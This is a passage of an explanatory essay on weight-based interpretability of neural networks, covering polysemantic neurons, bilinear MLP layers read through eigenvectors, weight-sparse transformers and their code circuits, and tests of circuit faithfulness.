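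Explanations like this can be right, but they are easy to invent after seeing the examples. A stronger test would use the explanation to predict which new inputs activate the neuron. The account of the V-shape neuron in InceptionV1 has some support of this kind. IBTimes UK reports that flames and fox faces with V shapes also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. When the essay appeared, Cammarata had not yet published the technical paper that was to accompany it.

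In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons can describe a model's circuits as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders can. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

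This shows that few neurons matter for one task, but a virtual weight has to make sense across all tasks. A neuron could have one clear role in verb agreement and another in computer code, and its output weights would have to serve both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This helps when explaining a single prompt. But if a neuron contributes different concepts on different prompts, a large weight from it still doesn't show which of them the later layer uses.

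Researchers have also found direct evidence of mixed neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Gorton found that sparse autoencoders could split some mixed neurons in InceptionV1 into features with clearer meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to group what activates a neuron by meaning, and applies this to neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It gives the example of a neuron that might respond to both causal relationships and uses of prepositions.

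Some of this disagreement is about how to count a neuron's functions. A method designed to divide a neuron's activity into groups will often find several, and Cammarata might regard the same groups as offshoots of one function. Model size could also matter, since Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons. Neurons might therefore work well as endpoints in a model with billions of parameters but badly in one with a single layer.

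Neel Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that one can understand part of what a neuron does but can't guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects could have a very different role when it fires with another neuron. Virtual weights make this problem worse, because a weight that serves a neuron's rare second role can be as large as one that serves its main role. A reader who knows only the main role would probably mistake the second role's weight for interference.

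A neuron can also mix features even when the layer has enough room for all of them. *suerposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons can store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). These directions don't overlap, but each neuron responds to both features. Suppose a later layer copies only the first feature, with the matrix

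| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four weights between neurons are necessary, but the only nonzero weight between features is a 1 from the first feature to itself. None of the four weights is interference, so no measure of interference would reduce them to one.

The scores that Turner and colleagues developed could help compare neurons and features more directly. One could compute the same model's virtual weights between neurons and then between features, and compare how many weights are needed in each case to keep the same loss. The researchers suggest using their scores this way, judging a basis to be better if more of its weights can be discarded. For large models, they expect to need estimates that require less computing, perhaps similar to ERA and TWERA.

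## Networks designed so that their weights can be read

Turner and colleagues had to sort through 331 million virtual weights because their model's training did nothing to make those weights easy to read. Researchers can also design a network so that its weights are easier to read. Bilinear MLP layers omit the nonlinear function that makes products of weights inexact. Weight-sparse transformers keep that function but set most weights to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to examine.

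### A layer that multiplies two linear maps

Many current language models use gated MLP layers. Such a layer multiplies its input x by two matrices, W and V, and applies a nonlinear function to one of the results. It then multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and applies an output matrix P. A bilinear layer drops the nonlinear function:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to read such a layer from its weights. Let wₐ and vₐ be the input weights of hidden neuron a. The neuron's activation is

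(wₐᵀx)(vₐᵀx) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x,

which is a quadratic form, a sum over pairs of inputs in which a fixed weight multiplies each product xᵢxⱼ. The order within a pair makes no difference, so one can average the matrix with its transpose without changing the result.

Now suppose that a later part of the model reads the output with a vector e, such as a token's row of the unembedding. It receives

eᵀy = xᵀQx, with Q = ½ Σₐ (eᵀP)ₐ (wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ).

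The numbers in eᵀP are ordinary virtual weights from the hidden neurons to the reader. Because the neurons have no threshold, one can continue the multiplication back through the layer, and Q is exact for every input. If x = Ez, where E is an earlier matrix and z is a vector of activations, the matrix for z is EᵀQE. Each entry of Q connects a pair of sources to one target, whereas an ordinary virtual weight connects a single source to one target.

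A matrix of pairs is hard to read directly, so Pearce and colleagues split it into eigenvectors. Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ of length one, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢᵀx)².

Each term squares the input's component along qᵢ, so the component's sign doesn't matter. The term raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

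For a layer with two inputs and one hidden neuron that computes x₁x₂, the matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ off the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½.

| Input | First term, (x₁ + x₂)²/4 | Second term, −(x₁ − x₂)²/4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

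Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and the terms cancel. The output is positive only when the inputs have the same sign.

Squares also avoid the cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, whose expanded weights cancel to zero. A bilinear neuron that compares the texture on the left (L) with the texture on the right (R) can compute (L − R)². The neuron's matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, so the neuron's dependence on texture is still visible in its weights.

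### Digits, clothes and the word "not"

Pearce and colleagues first trained small networks with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits and of clothes. They used each class's unembedding vector as e and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The clothing eigenvectors mostly detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

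The eigenvectors also showed that networks trained without added noise relied on pixels near the edge of the image, which the digits rarely touch. The researchers used these eigenvectors to build a pattern for the outer pixels that made a network misread digits. They did this without running the network or training the pattern.

For language, they trained a six-layer transformer on children's stories and used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after its MLP layers. One output feature makes words like "good" more likely after a negation. Its largest weights pair features for words like "not" with features that would otherwise promote negative words like "bad". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and works much like the two-input example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors, and adding a negation strengthens the one with the positive eigenvalue.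 Together, the two eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active.

The researchers chose this circuit because it was clear, but they also tested other features, including some in models with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on tokens where the feature was active. This result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell by only about 10%. The method therefore still needs data to find meaningful endpoints, even though the weights between them are exact. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, which may force unrelated things together when many eigenvectors matter.

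### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current models. Trained on the same amount of data, small language models reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU models needed 6% less data to match the bilinear result. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

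One can also convert an existing model. SwiGLU's nonlinear function is z·sigmoid(βz), which becomes the linear function z/2 when β is zero. The researchers gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training. As with the versions of GPT-2 without normalization, the result is a slightly different model, so its weights may not explain the original.

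Later work also replaces the softmax in attention. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that a 500-million-parameter model of this kind needed about 4% more data to match an ordinary one. Its author estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

With both changes, a whole transformer becomes a polynomial in its input. For a deep network, this polynomial is too large to write out, since each bilinear MLP layer doubles the highest power, and six of them can multiply 64 inputs together. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, instead work through the layers one at a time to measure exactly how similar two networks' functions are, without using any data. They trained an image classifier to label any house number stamped with a small black diamond as a 9. The new measure detected the change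 and located it in the class 9. They missed it when they compared the network's outputs with the original's on normal images, and when they compared the weight matrices directly. The measure shows which output differs between two networks, but someone still has to work out what the new weights respond to.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses the same mathematics to find features. Its features are polynomials of a model's activations, so they can describe curved shapes as well as straight directions. The field is still small. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts three substantive works on interpretability, including the paper by Pearce and colleagues.

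### A circuit that closes strings

Bilinear layers make the products exact but don't reduce their number. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the number of connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

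Training with sparse weights changes what the residual stream's entries, or channels, can mean, because it favours particular channels. One can rotate an ordinary model's stream freely, but rotating a sparse model's stream would fill its matrices with nonzero weights. Sparsity also makes most virtual weights exactly zero. If one neuron writes to four of 2,048 channels and a later neuron reads from four, with both sets chosen at random, the chance that they share any channel is about 0.8%. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to get sparse interactions without interference weights.

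To find the part of a model that performs a task, Gao and colleagues trained a mask to keep as few components as possible while the model still solved the task. They froze every other component at its average activation. The components, called nodes, are single neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the stream. The nonzero weights between nodes are called edges.

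One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
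3. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the kind of mark to the final token.
4. The copied number makes the matching closing mark more likely.

Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and ten other tokens get 0 each. The softmax gives the opening mark exp(6)/(exp(6) + 10), or 98% of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head writes 0.98 or −0.98.

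The circuit still contains a softmax and the MLP's nonlinear function, so multiplying its weights would not give an exact answer. It is readable because each step has so few inputs that a person can follow the nonlinear functions too. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses nine. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues hope that people could understand these neurons and channels without first choosing a task, although some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

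Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text to decide whether to close one or two square brackets. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model failed this way, and so did similarly capable dense models, whose weights are mostly nonzero. This circuit is harder to isolate, since its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

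### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with a similar loss on general code. Setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and the model more capable.

However, wide, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

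### When a small circuit misrepresents the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though only two of the three had them on a task about question marks. Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from and found four kinds of mismatch.

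- **A nonsense task.** The mask found about 30 nodes that followed a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", as in "when leo went to the woods, is", with over 95% accuracy. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about 10 nodes.
- **A missing attention pattern.** In the original model, a head attends strongly to the name. In the circuit, it attends to all tokens equally and works only because the remaining value channels respond to little besides names.
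- **Changed roles.** One node is positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the circuit.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** The task was to complete texts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In the examples used to find the circuit, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender.

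Drori ran the last search 100 times, and 77 runs solved the task well enough to count. Many of the circuits from these runs used the shortcut and almost always failed on texts where both people had the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those texts.

All the weights in these circuits are real. The error comes from choosing which other nodes to remove, because removing them changes the inputs to the remaining nodes. Normalization contributes to this error because it enlarges the remaining nodes' outputs, as it does when a single head is removed. When Drori held the normalization scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They handled new inputs better in one model and worse in another.

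Drori also replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The findings count against this way of selecting circuits, but Drori doesn't take them as evidence against sparse training. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is supported by more than its size, because they used it to predict a failure of the complete model. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the stricter test that researchers had applied to induction heads.

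### Testing single weights

Studying what each weight does across all text avoids the need to select a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers, removed each one and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python rules describing where the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

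To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. No rule could apply to more than half of all tokens. The last column counts only weights whose rules reliably passed across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
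|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still failed. Some failed because the rules were too limited. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit matters only inside an open string. Its best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, but 0.83, above the 0.75 needed to pass, when it could also use the previous eight tokens. Other weights have almost no effect on the loss, so there is little to explain. Even a rule that passes shows only when a weight matters. A rule for "inside a string" doesn't show whether the weight makes a closing quote more or less likely.

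### Choosing virtual weights during training

Sparse training can also apply to the substitute that researchers use to study a model. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) learned which virtual weights to keep while training the features they connect. For an earlier dictionary of features with decoder matrix D and a later one with encoder matrix E, the basic form is

V = M ⊙ (E D),

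where each entry of the mask M is one or zero. A later feature adds up the activations of earlier features times their weights in V. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original model's activations and penalizes every one in the mask. For example, if three earlier features have weights of 2, 0.5 and −1 and the mask is (1, 0, 1), only the weights of 2 and −1 remain. A useful inhibitory weight can survive, which TWERA would miss if the target were always silent.

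Drori tried this on Pythia-70m. Many connections made sense, such as those from features for "of" to one for capitalized words after "of". But that feature had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts, where one general feature might have been enough. Many features also stopped activating during training, and reconstruction was poor. Drori doubted that the connections were much more informative than the largest virtual weights between ordinary features, but had not compared them. The method uses attention patterns from the original model and, in its simplest form, stores a mask entry for every pair of features, which is about 17 million entries for each pair of dictionaries with 4,096 features each.

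### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A readable model is more useful if it reveals something about the models people use. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" before each attention and MLP layer. A bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training objectives were accurate translations and good predictions from runs that started in one model and finished in the other.

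In one experiment, both models had four layers and had to close a string that began with a double quote. The researchers set the sparse model's channel for quote type to its value for a single quote, translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second experiment, they changed a channel for lines that should end in a colon, such as "while True". The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

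These results show that the dense model has directions for such properties and uses them in its predictions. They don't show that it computes these properties through the same connections, because a bridge translates activations, not weights. The bracket-counting failure more strongly suggests a shared mechanism, since it also occurred in dense models, but different mechanisms could fail on the same long lists.

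Gao and colleagues propose using bridged models to study superposition and interference weights in dense models. Explaining a whole frontier model this way would take too much compute, so they suggest training a sparse model on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal. The risk is that a circuit can fit every example in a narrow set by following a rule that the original model doesn't use, as Drori's pronoun circuits show.
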